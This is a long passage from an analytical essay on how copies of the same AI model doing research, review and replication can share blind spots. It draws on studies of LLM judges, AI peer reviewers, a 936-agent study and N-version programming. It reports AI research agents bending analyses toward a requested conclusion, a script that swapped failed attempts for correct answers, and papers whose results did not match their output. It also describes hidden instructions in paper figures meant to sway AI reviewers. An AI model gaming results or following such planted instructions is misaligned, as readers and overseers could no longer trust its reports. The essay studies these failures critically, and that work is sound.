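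However, their results don't support a clean split between design and verdict. In two of the three data sets, the instructions to seek support also produced lower p-values, so the agents' statistical results changed along with their conclusions. Bertran and colleagues' strongest instructions openly encouraged the agents to keep trying analyses until one worked, which may explain the difference from the immigration study. In the television data, the p-values changed little, and the pattern was closer to what Alizadeh and colleagues found.

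This matters because many users are likely to give copies similar instructions. Scientists often hope that their hypothesis is right, and a laboratory or software company could put a request for supportive findings into a template that thousands of people use. Human analysts given the same request would probably respond in different ways, and some would refuse. If 100 users gave Claude Code the immigration data and the confirmatory prompt, about 90 would get a report that supports the hypothesis, compared with about 10 under the neutral prompt.

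Those 90 reports would be almost worthless as evidence. A neutral run supports a false hypothesis 10 percent of the time, so one supportive verdict can multiply the odds in the hypothesis's favour by at most 10. With the confirmatory prompt, that rate is 90 percent and the limit is 1/0.9, or about 1.1. Even five supportive verdicts from independent runs could then multiply the odds by at most about 1.7. A reader who didn't know about the prompt would give the reports far too much weight, but could find the problem by comparing the estimates themselves.

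## Review and replication by the same model

Reviewers and replicators are supposed to catch what an author missed. If copies of a few models do most research, they will probably do much of the checking too. AI models have already begun to review papers. *LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) cites an analysis by Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text. The company flagged 21 percent of the 75,800 reviews for ICLR 2026, a machine-learning conference, as entirely AI-generated.

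### How a good reviewer can miss most errors

Suppose researchers test an AI reviewer on 80 errors from papers by many different authors. The model can easily recognise 70, and it catches 63 of them. The other ten fall in its blind spots, so it would probably have made them itself. It catches only one of these. Its score is 64 out of 80, or 80 percent.

A copy of the same model then writes a set of papers that also contain 80 errors. Far more of these are in the model's blind spots, because the author rereads its drafts and removes many of the errors it can recognise. The table assumes that 60 of the 80 are blind-spot errors and that the reviewer's catch rates stay the same.

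| | Errors in the test | Caught | Errors in the copy's papers | Caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors the model can recognise | 70 | 63 | 20 | 18 |
| Errors in its blind spots | 10 | 1 | 60 | 6 |
| Total | 80 | 64 (80%) | 80 | 24 (30%) |

The reviewer now catches only 30 percent of the errors, and 54 of the 56 it misses come from blind spots. If a reviewer with different weaknesses caught 60 percent of errors both inside and outside those blind spots, it would do worse on the test but catch 48 of the errors in these papers, twice as many as the first reviewer.

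Readers who relied on the test score would trust the reviewed papers too much. Suppose three papers in ten contain one serious error and the reviewer never rejects a sound paper. If the reviewer caught 80 percent of the errors, 8 percent of the papers that passed would contain one. If it caught only 30 percent, 23 percent of the papers that passed would contain one.

Adding reviewers helps if each copy has an independent chance of noticing a blind-spot error. If that chance is 10 percent, at least one of ten copies will notice the error about 65 percent of the time. But if all ten notice only the same six errors out of 60, the last nine reviews add almost nothing.

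Blind-spot errors also do the most harm, because copies of the model repeat them in paper after paper. The literature then looks consistent, so nobody has a reason to investigate. A random slip appears in only one paper, and the next paper on the subject will probably contradict it.

### A model checking its own answers

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct an error in their own output even though they correct the identical error when it is presented as someone else's. This blind spot averaged 64.5 percent across the main group of models and was 41.4 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. An easy remedy, which *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends, is to review the draft in a new session, where the model sees it as outside text. A fresh copy should catch more of the errors that the model knows how to recognise, but it has the same weights as the copy that wrote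 the draft and so no additional knowledge.

Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models as both solvers and checkers on nine sets of problems. They measured how much a checker improves the answers that a user keeps:

gain = share of accepted answers that are right − share of all answers that are right

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 answers right. If a checker accepts 54 of the right answers and 20 of the 40 wrong ones, 73 percent of the accepted answers are right, a gain of 13 percentage points. If it accepts 54 of the right answers and 36 of the wrong ones, it accepts 90 percent of each, so only 60 percent of the accepted answers are right and the check is useless.

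The gain was smallest when models checked their own answers and largest when they checked answers from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong answers from themselves or their own family. Lu and colleagues suggest that strong reasoning models gain little from a separate check because they already check their work while solving the problem. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96 percent of the outputs from the Qwen3 family. The errors left after that first check are presumably the hardest for the model to detect.

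However, a model's own errors aren't always the hardest for it to catch. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), which covers difficult mathematics, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were both worst at catching errors in Gemini's answers, so GPT-5 was better at catching its own errors than Gemini's. All three models compared caught errors by the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4, more easily than errors by the other two. Evidently, a strong model can make errors that are hard for any model to find.

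### Judges that resemble the author

When no answer key exists, developers often ask one model to judge another's answers. Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark free-text answers from 39 models to hard exam questions. All nine gave higher scores to models that resembled them on CAPA, the measure of agreement described earlier, with an average correlation of 0.84. Some of this correlation reflects ability, because weaker models also resemble a capable judge less. After Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy, the correlations still ranged from 0.35 to 0.65.

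One of the judges, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71 percent of the answers from a smaller Qwen model as correct but only 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model was right 51 percent of the time and the smaller Qwen model 41 percent.

This bias can arise even when the judge doesn't favor a familiar style. Without an answer key, a judge has to compare each answer with the one it would give, so it will tend to accept mistakes it would have made itself. Barring a model from judging its own work won't solve the problem if the replacement judge makes similar mistakes.

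A panel of different models can still make correlated errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models had to decide whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither, and the answer key was the majority view of 100 people. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which made the nine models worth only 2.18 independent judges.

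The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. On two other sets of questions, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points, although a user would need an answer key to know which judge was best. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, whereas Kohli calculates that independent judges would have been wrong about 0.02 percent of the time.

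Some of these errors are debatable, because people also disagree about many of the sentences. But even on questions where at least 80 percent of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.67 independent ones. The judges also shared a leaning toward "contradiction". About half of the confusions on questions that all nine got wrong involved giving that answer, though it was correct for only 16.5 percent of all the questions. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised their error correlation to 0.46.

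Kohli estimates that a panel of people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 independent judges, about twice the figure for the models. The comparison favours people because the answer key is their own majority view, so it can't reveal a blind spot that most of them share.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on choosing the better of two responses. Strong judges from different developers had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 among three Gemini models. The correlation between a strong judge and a small open-weight one (a model anyone can download and run) was only 0.07.

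Replacing one of two strong judges with an open-weight judge would prevent few shared errors, despite the lower correlation. The strong judges were wrong about 11 percent of the time and the open-weight ones about 34 percent. By the formula for false agreement given earlier, two strong judges would both choose the worse response in about 5.3 percent of cases, and a strong and an open-weight judge would do so in about 4.8 percent. In another 29 percent of cases, the open-weight judge would be wrong and the strong judge right, so the user would have many false alarms to sort out.

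Shared errors can also mislead a researcher who counts each judge's vote as a separate observation. Hossain and colleagues simulated comparisons that each used 100 response pairs, with votes from ten open-weight judges on every pair. On one type of question, treating all 1,000 votes as independent produced a statistically significant difference in 79 percent of the comparisons, versus 52 percent when each pair counted as one observation.

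### AI reviewers of scientific papers

Reviewing a paper is harder than judging a short answer, but AI reviewers do well by some measures. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) compares an automated reviewer's decisions to accept or reject papers with those of a conference. The reviewer's balanced accuracy, which is the average of its accuracy on accepted papers and its accuracy on rejected papers, was 69 percent. Human reviewers scored 66 percent, though on papers from a different conference.

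Agreement between human reviewers is a low standard. In experiments at the NeurIPS conference in 2014 and 2021, a second committee rejected about half of the papers that the first accepted. Two reviewers can also reach the same decision for different reasons, so matching decisions are weak evidence of which flaws a reviewer catches.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had 45 scientists rate 2,960 individual criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals. The criticisms came from the official human reviews and from agents running on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. On a combined measure of whether the criticisms were correct, important and well supported, GPT-5.2 scored 60.0 percent, compared with 48.2 percent for the top-rated human reviewer of each paper.

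The criticisms of two AI reviewers overlapped by 21 percent, compared with 3 percent for two human reviewers. Copies of one model would probably overlap even more, since these three models came from different developers. The limit of five criticisms per AI review may have increased the overlap by pushing all three models toward the most obvious problems.

About a quarter of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. Adding a first AI reviewer to a human panel could therefore help a lot, but a panel of AI reviewers would lose much of the variety of a human panel. The AI reviewers also had recurring weaknesses that the human reviewers did not, such as limited knowledge of a subfield's conventions.

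Dishonest authors can also exploit a shared weakness. *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter on AI and scientific practice, describes a Retraction Watch report on published papers whose figures contain hidden instructions for AI reviewers to give a positive assessment. A hidden instruction that works on one copy will probably work on most others, much as one attack worked on every identically configured computer in the security examples.

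### What 936 research agents missed

The broadest test of agents checking each other's research is *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026), a November 2026 study led by alphaXiv, which runs a platform for discussing papers. In the study, 936 agents from 35 human-run laboratories worked for twelve weeks and produced 936 studies. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People chose the topics and budgets but were not supposed to write code or edit papers.

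In the final week, one laboratory founded a journal that handled 1,408 reviews for about four cents each. Its referees, which read only the text and not the code, caught the flaw in 11 of 16 broken drafts. But they raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, because those versions disclosed the limitation. An objection was only 1.1 times as likely for a broken draft as for a corrected one, so it was almost useless for telling them apart.

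Reading the code worked much better. While the referee panel was unavailable, the journal's editor agent read the code of three waiting submissions and found a serious problem in each within 15 minutes. One script had replaced failed attempts with the correct answer. After the editor posted a warning, another agent checked its own submission and withdrew it because benchmark answers had leaked into the experiment. Without the leak, accuracy fell from 91.7 to 64.6 percent, and the result was no longer statistically significant.

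The text-only referees still produced criticisms worth testing. A guest editor turned 276 of their criticisms into scripts and ran them on the papers' data. The headline conclusion failed in 77 of the 156 tests of major criticisms and in 24 of the 120 tests of minor ones. The referees could partly tell important objections from minor ones, but running the scripts showed which objections were right.

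*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar difference in 117 computer science papers written by three agents. A reviewer that saw only the text gave Claude Code's papers an average of 5.45 out of 10, about the same as human submissions to a leading conference (5.42). When agent reviewers could also inspect the code and logs, each writing agent's average score fell by 0.4 to 0.9 points. A manual check found results that didn't match the experimental output in 5 percent of Codex's papers, 31 percent of Claude Code's and 77 percent of Kimi Code's.

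In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in 30 papers and compared 12 AI reviewers. They conclude that tools help when they supply something the model lacks. On machine-learning papers, for example, looking up cited papers gave their system no clear advantage in catching citation errors, apparently because the models already knew that literature. Planted errors may differ from the errors a model makes itself, so a model that scores well on such a test may not do as well when reviewing papers written by its copies.

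Access to code does not correct a shared mistake in interpreting the results. Maier reports that agents in the alphaXiv study recomputed headline findings from the saved output and reproduced every claim they tested. But 68 percent of 552 abstracts with null results treated a non-significant result as proof that there was no effect. This inference is wrong because a small experiment can easily miss a real effect. People often make the same mistake, so the models may have learned it from them. Some agents also mistook technical faults for discoveries, and one plotted thousands of errors from a usage limit as a "collapse" of self-improvement.

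Maier says the agents shared blind spots because many ran on the same model families, but gives no figure for how often this happened. Some agents also corrected themselves effectively, and 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly revised one of their own claims before publication.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* (2026) also reports that the study found the agents' research more rigorous than human work but with far fewer novel concepts. Maier describes two comparisons behind this finding. In one, two Gemini models rated 202 agent studies and matched human preprints on a ten-point scale. The agent studies scored 2.01 points higher on rigour and 0.39 lower on novelty. This is weak evidence, because both judges came from one developer and saw only the text. The study found that all 21 text-only judging set-ups it tested failed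 a basic check using scrambled text.

The other comparison covered continual learning, which means teaching a model new things without making it forget old ones. Of 125 agent studies, 20 percent introduced a new method, phenomenon, benchmark, metric or problem setting, compared with 90 percent of 166 human papers. The human papers had all been accepted at major conferences, which favour novelty, while the agent studies had passed no such selection. That probably explains part of this large gap, but seems unlikely to explain all of it.

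### Checks that depend less on a model's judgement

The table ranks five checks from the most to the least dependent on a model's judgement.

| Check | What decides the result | What it cannot catch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reading the paper | The reviewer's knowledge and reasoning | Errors the reviewer would also make, or that leave no trace in the text |
| Re-running the code | The computer's output | A wrong method, faulty data or a wrong interpretation |
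| Collecting fresh data | New observations | An error of measurement or analysis that affects both data sets |
| Running a physical experiment | The behaviour of the material or organism | A faulty design or a wrong explanation of a real effect |
| Checking a formal proof | A proof-checking program | A statement that differs from the intended claim |

A reviewer can read a whole paper, from hypothesis to conclusion, with little effort, but can compare it only with work that it knows or can find. Torres describes a test in which René Bekkers used 15 AI literature tools to search for 48 known replications. The best tool found about a third, and all 15 together found half. If each tool had found just five at random, together they would have found about 80 percent. The tools probably missed many of the same studies, perhaps because some were hard to find by any method.

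Re-running the code shows whether it produces the numbers in the paper. If a survey records a missing age as 99 and a research agent treats these people as 99 years old, running the same code again gives the same wrong average. If another copy of the model writes new code from the paper's description, it would avoid a random typing error but might misread the 99s in the same way. Carefully comparing the code with the paper can catch more errors. Torres cites an example from Carlisle Rainey of Florida State University, in which a researcher meant the number 2 as a variance but the software treated it as a standard deviation. Rainey argues that coding agents would catch errors of this kind, which human reviewers routinely miss.

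Fresh data protect against a finding that was an accident of the original sample, but they wouldn't fix the survey error if the next survey also recorded missing ages as 99. A replicator also has to decide which variables to control for, and copies of the same model often make the same choices.

A randomised experiment removes some of those choices, because random assignment makes the groups comparable on average. Its result can also contradict something that every copy believes. But laboratories that all used the same misidentified cells would still agree on a wrong conclusion, as in the HeLa episode. Someone also has to explain the result. If a drug shrinks a tumour, the experiment doesn't by itself show that the drug worked through the protein the researchers had in mind.

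Experiments are also slow and costly, and in biomedicine each one gives only part of the answer, as Zitnik notes in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (2026). Automated laboratories could help, but Google DeepMind says they suit only some fields and can't make cells grow faster. Many fields may therefore get far more AI reviews than experiments.

A formal proof depends least on a model's judgement, because a program such as Lean checks every step. But Lean can't check whether the formal statement means what its author intended. If a model accidentally writes assumptions that contradict each other, Lean will accept a correct proof of any conclusion from them, even though that proof doesn't answer the original question.

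Torres describes a subtler case from November 2026. An OpenAI preprint states that the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how fast the work grows as the matrices get larger, is exactly 9/4. Proving this requires showing that no method can do better. The paper's theorem covers methods that use division, but its Lean proof covers only those that don't. Mathematicians have known since Volker Strassen's work in the 1970s how to remove division from such calculations with little extra computation, so the full theorem may well follow, but Lean has not checked that step.

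Someone therefore still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, and a copy of the model that wrote them could misread them in the same way. Reading them is usually much less work than reading the whole proof. For Alpöge's 17-million-line proof, mathematicians can check what Lean has verified long before they understand why it is true. Torres reports that a group of mathematicians has proposed a public project to extract a version of the proof that people can read.

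## When a uniform research community does better or worse

Besides reviewing and replicating finished work, a research community has to choose which approaches to try and how many people to put on each. Philosophers and economists have studied this choice, mostly with human scientists in mind, using calculations and computer simulations. These are too simple to predict what will happen in a real field, but they help explain when uniformity hurts research and when it does little harm.

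### Why some should pursue the weaker theory

In *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, Kitcher (1990) imagines two rival theories in chemistry, one 51 percent likely to be true and the other 49 percent. A chemist who wants to work on the true theory should choose the first. But if every chemist does so, nobody develops the second, which is almost as likely to be true. Continental drift could have been neglected in a similar way. In the 1920s and 1930s, calculations seemed to show that moving the continents would take impossibly large forces, and only a few geologists, such as Alexander du Toit, kept developing the idea.

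Kitcher then works out how a community should divide its effort. Some chemists want to find the structure of a molecule, and they can either use X-rays or build physical models by guesswork. If n chemists use a method, then

chance that the method succeeds = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the method's chance of success with unlimited workers, and k measures how quickly extra workers help. Kitcher assumes that at most one of the methods will work. With N chemists in total, the best number to put on the more promising method is

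n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 100 chemists, p is 60 percent for X-rays and 30 percent for model building, and k is 0.05 for both. Each extra chemist working on a method closes about 5 percent of the gap between its current chance of success and its maximum.

| How the chemists choose | Using X-rays | Building models | Chance of finding the structure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone takes the more promising method | 100 | 0 | 60% |
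| Best division for the community | 57 | 43 | 83% |
| Everyone tries to win a prize | 72 | 28 | 81% |

The hundredth chemist to work on X-rays adds almost nothing, while the first few to work on model building add a lot. But if there are only ten chemists, then by the formula, all of them should work on X-rays. Dividing the work therefore matters more in a large community, and copies of an AI model could make the scientific workforce very large.

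The last row of the table shows Kitcher's most surprising result. If everyone on the successful method has an equal chance of winning a prize, a crowded method becomes less attractive and some chemists move to the other one. Ambition then brings the community close to the best division between the methods, although no chemist is trying to help the community. This can fail if a method needs many people before it makes any progress, because a single chemist gains nothing by switching to it. Kitcher suggests that laboratory directors may solve this problem, because they can move a whole group at once.

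If each copy of a model chose the most promising method, they would all choose X-rays. An operator who runs a thousand copies can easily assign 430 of them to model building, but this doesn't help when a thousand separate users each ask the same model which method to use. Dividing the work also requires somebody to have thought of the second method.

### When sharing results ends the search early

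Scientists also influence each other's choices by sharing results. Zollman (2007) studied this in a simulation that two economists had proposed. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) explains the simulation with an example about doctors. An old drug works for 50 percent of patients and a new one works for 50.1 percent, but the doctors know only that the new one is either slightly better or slightly worse. In each round, every doctor gives 1,000 patients the drug that seems better, then updates that opinion using their own results and those of the colleagues they hear from.

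If all the doctors come to prefer the old drug, nobody tests the new one, so no further evidence can correct them. This can easily happen by chance, because the new drug will cure fewer than half of 1,000 patients about 46 percent of the time. A few unlucky batches can persuade every doctor to abandon the new drug at once if they all see every result. Somebody is more likely to keep using the new drug until its advantage shows if each doctor sees only two colleagues' results. In Zollman's simulations, communities that shared less took longer to agree but were more often right.

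The history of stomach ulcers shows how one influential result can end a search. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Palmer examined stomach tissue from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living there. Most researchers then abandoned the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. But Palmer had used a stain that shows the responsible bacterium poorly. Robin Warren and Barry Marshall published their evidence for the bacterium in 1984 and later won a Nobel Prize.

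Rosenstock and colleagues repeated Zollman's simulations with a wider range of numbers and found that sharing less helps only when the problem is hard. In a group of six doctors, sharing less raised the chance of settling on the better drug by only about 2 percentage points if that drug worked for 51 percent of patients, and by almost nothing if it worked for 53 percent. Bad luck rarely misleads anyone about a drug that works for 53 percent of patients, because it will cure fewer than half of 1,000 patients only about 3 percent of the time.

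Larger communities also gain little from sharing less, because they collect more data in each round. With 100 doctors and the original 50.1 percent, full sharing led to the right answer 99.12 percent of the time and took 20 rounds on average. When each doctor saw only two colleagues' results, the community was always right but took 1,977 rounds.

Rosenstock and colleagues therefore think it is poor advice to tell real communities to share less, because communities seldom know in advance how hard their problem is. Collecting more data, or sometimes testing the option that looks worse, would work better. They accept Zollman's broader point that a community benefits from some disagreement before it settles on an answer. In *Beliefs and Social Networks*, Zollman (2025) also ties the value of diversity to hard problems. He cites several experiments in which groups of people sometimes searched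 better when they saw less of each other's work.

Sharing less also has a weakness when the researchers are copies of a model: it can preserve differences of opinion but can't create them. Suppose each of six doctors is equally likely to start out favouring either drug. If they form their opinions independently, all six will favour the worse drug only 1.6 percent of the time, but six copies with the same starting opinion will do so half the time. When all six favour the worse drug, nobody tests the better one, however little they share. Telling some copies to test the option they consider worse would solve this, and should be easier with copies than with ambitious scientists.

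Giving copies different information might also help. In simulations reported in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network* (Gomez and Lazer, 2019), communities did best in the long run when neighbours had similar knowledge, because this kept knowledge varied across the community. However, communities did best when neighbours had different abilities.

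### Whether diversity beats ability

A stronger claim is that a varied group can outperform a group of the best individuals. Hong and Page (2004) offered a simulation and a theorem as support in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*. The mathematician Abigail Thompson argues in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* that neither supports the claim.

The simulation uses a circle of 2,000 numbered places, each with a random value, and the aim is to find the highest value. A solver is a list of three different step lengths between 1 and 20, which gives 6,840 possible solvers. It moves ahead by one of its steps whenever that leads to a higher value, and stops when none of the three does. Hong and Page found that ten random solvers working together did better than a team of the ten solvers that scored best alone.

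Thompson repeated the simulation and got the same result. In one of these runs, the best ten solvers often used the same steps in a different order, so they had only 10 different step lengths between them, while a random ten had 19. This may explain the result, because a group gets stuck only where none of its steps leads higher. With random values, that should happen at about one place in 11 for the best ten and one in 20 for the random ten.

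Thompson credits randomness instead of diversity. Groups with the highest possible score on Hong and Page's measure of diversity did worse than a typical random group. But that measure compares two lists of steps position by position, so it treats 1, 2, 3 and 3, 1, 2 as completely different, even though they allow the same moves. Thompson's result may therefore be stronger evidence against the measure than against the benefit of having different steps.

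The theorem assumes that the best solver sometimes gets stuck, that some other solver can always make progress from there, and that several copies of one solver do no better than one. A group containing every kind of solver will then always succeed, while a group of copies of the best solver will sometimes fail. Thompson corrects an error in the theorem and calls the result trivial, since the conclusion is nearly contained in the assumptions. Thompson also notes that algorithms can be copied exactly but people can't. The theorem therefore has no bearing on hiring, because employers can't choose among thousands of exact copies of each applicant.

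This objection is weaker for AI models, because an operator can choose between fifty copies of the best model and a mixture of models. But two of the assumptions are still a problem. Copies of a language model don't behave identically, and the eight programming agents described earlier ended up with different solutions. More importantly, if all the available models share a blind spot, no member of the mixed group can make progress when the others are stuck.

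Hong and Page's random values also make the problem unusually hard, because neighbouring values are unrelated and a solver can't learn which direction is promising. Zollman notes that diversity matters little on smoother problems, which most individuals can solve alone. A replication in *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that Hong and Page's simulations can't reliably show when.

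### A landscape of research strategies

Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin's simulation is the most direct attempt to apply this kind of work to AI. It uses an NK landscape, which models problems where the value of one choice depends on others. A research strategy consists of N yes-or-no decisions, and its quality is the average of their contributions. How much each decision contributes also depends on K other decisions.

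Suppose a team looking for a drug has two choices to make, so N is 2. It can use old or new prediction software, and an old or new laboratory test. The value of each choice depends on the other, so K is 1.

| Software | Test | Software's contribution | Test's contribution | Quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old | Old | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| New | Old | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Old | New | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
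| New | New | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

A team with the old software and the old test would do best to change both. But either change alone lowers quality from 0.6 to 0.4, so a team that tries one change at a time keeps both as they are. If K were 0, the value of each choice would not depend on the other, and the team could reach the best strategy by improving one thing at a time.

Fazelpour and colleagues used 20 decisions, which allow just over a million strategies, and set K to 5 or 9. The AI can advise on ten of the decisions, such as how to analyse data. The other ten concern things like animal studies and whether patients will take the drug as instructed. The main simulations have 100 teams, which start with random strategies. Each team has its own random set of 5, 10 or 15 decisions that it can explore without help. In each round, a team does one of three things:

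- It looks at the teams it is in contact with and copies the most successful one's strategy, if that is better than its own. The chance of this is 10 or 20 percent.
- Otherwise, it may ask the AI and follow the advice if that improves its strategy. The share of these rounds spent asking the AI ranges from 12.5 to 87.5 percent.
- If it does neither, it changes one of its own decisions at random and keeps the change if it helps.

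Each of these uses up the round, even if the team rejects what it finds. Fazelpour and colleagues ran every setting 1,000 times and compared the results with those of similar communities without AI.

### Uniform, randomised and personalised advice

The first version of the AI gives uniform advice. It finds the most successful team in the whole community and recommends that team's ten computational choices to everyone who asks. In the drug example, it would recommend the new software to a team that still uses the old test. That team would see quality fall to 0.4, reject the advice and lose a round.

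The results depended on how easily the problem split into the AI's half and the other half. With K at 9, each decision's contribution depended on ten decisions, including itself. When at least eight of the ten were in the same half, light or moderate use of the AI improved the final strategies. When seven or fewer were in the same half, the AI made little difference at best, and heavy use made the community worse off.

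Uniform advice reduced diversity by 25 percent on average. Fazelpour and colleagues counted the decisions on which each pair of teams differed, averaged that count across pairs, and added up the averages over the whole search. The loss was largest on problems that split easily into parts. The community often improved on these problems because the teams were agreeing on choices that worked for nearly everyone. So a fall in diversity doesn't by itself show that AI is harming a field.

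Uniform advice did harm in two ways. It drew teams toward the best strategy found so far before anyone had found a better one, and it used up rounds that teams could have spent exploring. The harm was greater for more capable communities. Teams that could explore only 5 of the 20 decisions themselves kept a small benefit to the end, but for teams that could explore 15, the AI helped early on and often made the final result worse than it would have been without it. A field that judges AI by its first few years could therefore wrongly conclude that it helps in the long run.

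Fazelpour and colleagues then tested two remedies. The first, randomised advice, was to adopt the computational choices of a team drawn at random from the top tenth. The second, personalised advice, was to make the single computational change that would most improve a team's whole strategy.

| Type of advice | Problem that splits easily | Problem that doesn't split easily | Effect on diversity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
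| Uniform | Helps with light or moderate use | Little help, harmful with heavy use | Falls |
| Randomised | Helps, even with heavier use | Little help, harmful with heavy use | Falls |
| Personalised | Helps, but by less | Helps substantially | Holds steady or rises slightly with lighter use |

Randomised advice stops everyone from copying one team, but the choices it recommends may still not suit the team that receives them. Results from another version of the AI support this explanation. Like uniform advice, this version copied another team's ten computational choices, but it picked the team whose choices would work best with the recipient's other decisions. It did much better than uniform advice, so fitting the advice to the team was an important part of the benefit.

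On problems that split completely, randomised advice did slightly better than personalised advice. Recommending the best single change each time can lead a team to a strategy that no single change improves, as in the drug example. An AI that could recommend two changes at once did better. The community also did better when teams focused their own exploration on decisions the AI couldn't advise on.

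The simulation probably makes personalised advice look too good. Its AI has access to a team's whole strategy and predicts exactly how each change will turn out. Real teams leave much of what they do unwritten, and real predictions are often wrong. Fazelpour and colleagues also tested an AI that sometimes recommended a random change, and it did only slightly worse. But those mistakes were random, and the simulation does not include an AI that makes the same mistake for every team.

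The simulation also has one AI advising 100 teams with different strategies and skills. If copies of a model ran the teams too, they would start out more alike, so the community would have less diversity to lose and less chance of finding something new.

### If everyone misjudges the results

All of these studies assume that a community can recognise success. Kitcher's chemists know a correct structure when they find one, and Hong and Page's solvers can see the exact value of each place. Zollman's doctors have noisy results, but the noise averages out. In Fazelpour and colleagues' simulation, teams judge every change immediately and accurately, so bad advice sets them back only a round. Fazelpour and colleagues say the setback is likely to be far greater in real science, because researchers often want AI advice on things they can't judge themselves.

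A shared error in judgement would remove this protection. Suppose the AI recommends a harmful change, and each team has a 10 percent chance of mistaking it for an improvement. If 100 teams judge independently, about ten will adopt the change and about 90 will keep a better strategy that others can later copy. If all the teams rely on copies of one model that make the same judgement, there is a 10 percent chance that every team will adopt the change, leaving none with the better strategy for comparison.

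More data can make a shared error worse. In the doctors example, the new drug works for 50.1 percent of patients. If a shared fault in the records lowers the recorded rate to 49.9 percent, each new batch of patients will tend to count against the better drug, and a larger community will reject it sooner. Collecting more data, as Rosenstock and colleagues recommend, would then make everyone more confident in the wrong answer. The ulcer study had this kind of fault, since examining more patients with the same stain would probably have led to the same conclusion.

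Personalised advice wouldn't help much either. If a model overrates a statistical method, it could lead 100 teams with different starting points to use it. Their strategies might still look varied while sharing the same flaw.

Variety can still help if the fault is in one particular test and not in everything the community uses to judge success. When He and colleagues made their agents try more varied changes, more of the gain carried over to other tests. Part of it still didn't, and the researchers knew this only because they had tests the agents weren't using.

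## Diverse models and other remedies

The most obvious remedy for errors that copies of a model share is to use different models. Engineers tried the same idea with human programmers long before language models existed, and their results are a useful guide to how much it can help.

### Programs that failed together

In N-version programming, several people or teams separately write programs for the same task. A computer runs all the programs and takes the majority output. This works best if the programs fail on different inputs, because the correct programs can then outvote the wrong one.

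In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. They had 27 students at two American universities write programs that decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, and told the students not to discuss the work with each other. They ran each program on a million test cases after it had passed an initial 200.

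The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and even the worst was right on 99 percent of the inputs. But at least two programs failed on 1,255 of the inputs, about ten times as many as expected if their failures were independent. Eight programs failed on two of those inputs.

Using two universities didn't prevent this, because the shared faults turned up at both. About half of all the faults involved more than one program. For example, more than one student forgot that three points lie on a straight line if the angle they form is 180 degrees, not only if it is 0. Knight and Leveson suggest that ordinary testing may catch mistakes that only one programmer makes but miss misconceptions that many people share. They limit their conclusion to this one task and don't claim the method is useless.

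Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Let θ be the share of programmers whose program would fail on a particular input. For two programmers chosen at random,

chance that both programs fail = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

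Independence predicts only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, which is very unlikely in practice.

Suppose programs never fail on 99 percent of inputs, and on the other 1 percent each has an independent one-in-ten chance of failing. One program then fails on 1,000 inputs in a million, and two fail together on 100. If failures were independent across all inputs, two programs would fail together on only one input in a million. With three programs, a majority fails on 280 inputs in a million, which is a real improvement on the 1,000 for a single program but far more than the three expected if failures were independent across all inputs.

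Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended this to programs written by different methods. They replaced the variance with a covariance, which measures how much programs from the two methods tend to fail on the same inputs. If programs from one method tend to fail where those from the other succeed, they can fail together even less often than independence predicts. Copies of a model are like programs written by one method, and adding a different model helps to the extent that it tends to fail on different questions.

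### The same task for coding agents

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the missile task to five agent systems running 23 models in three programming languages. Of the 69 programs they requested, 48 passed the 200 test cases. On a million further inputs, at least two programs failed together 429 times, compared with 115 expected if failures were independent.

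Using different agent systems often did not prevent shared failures. Ron and colleagues found 158 pairs of programs from different systems in which both programs failed on some inputs, and in 87 of those pairs the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them.

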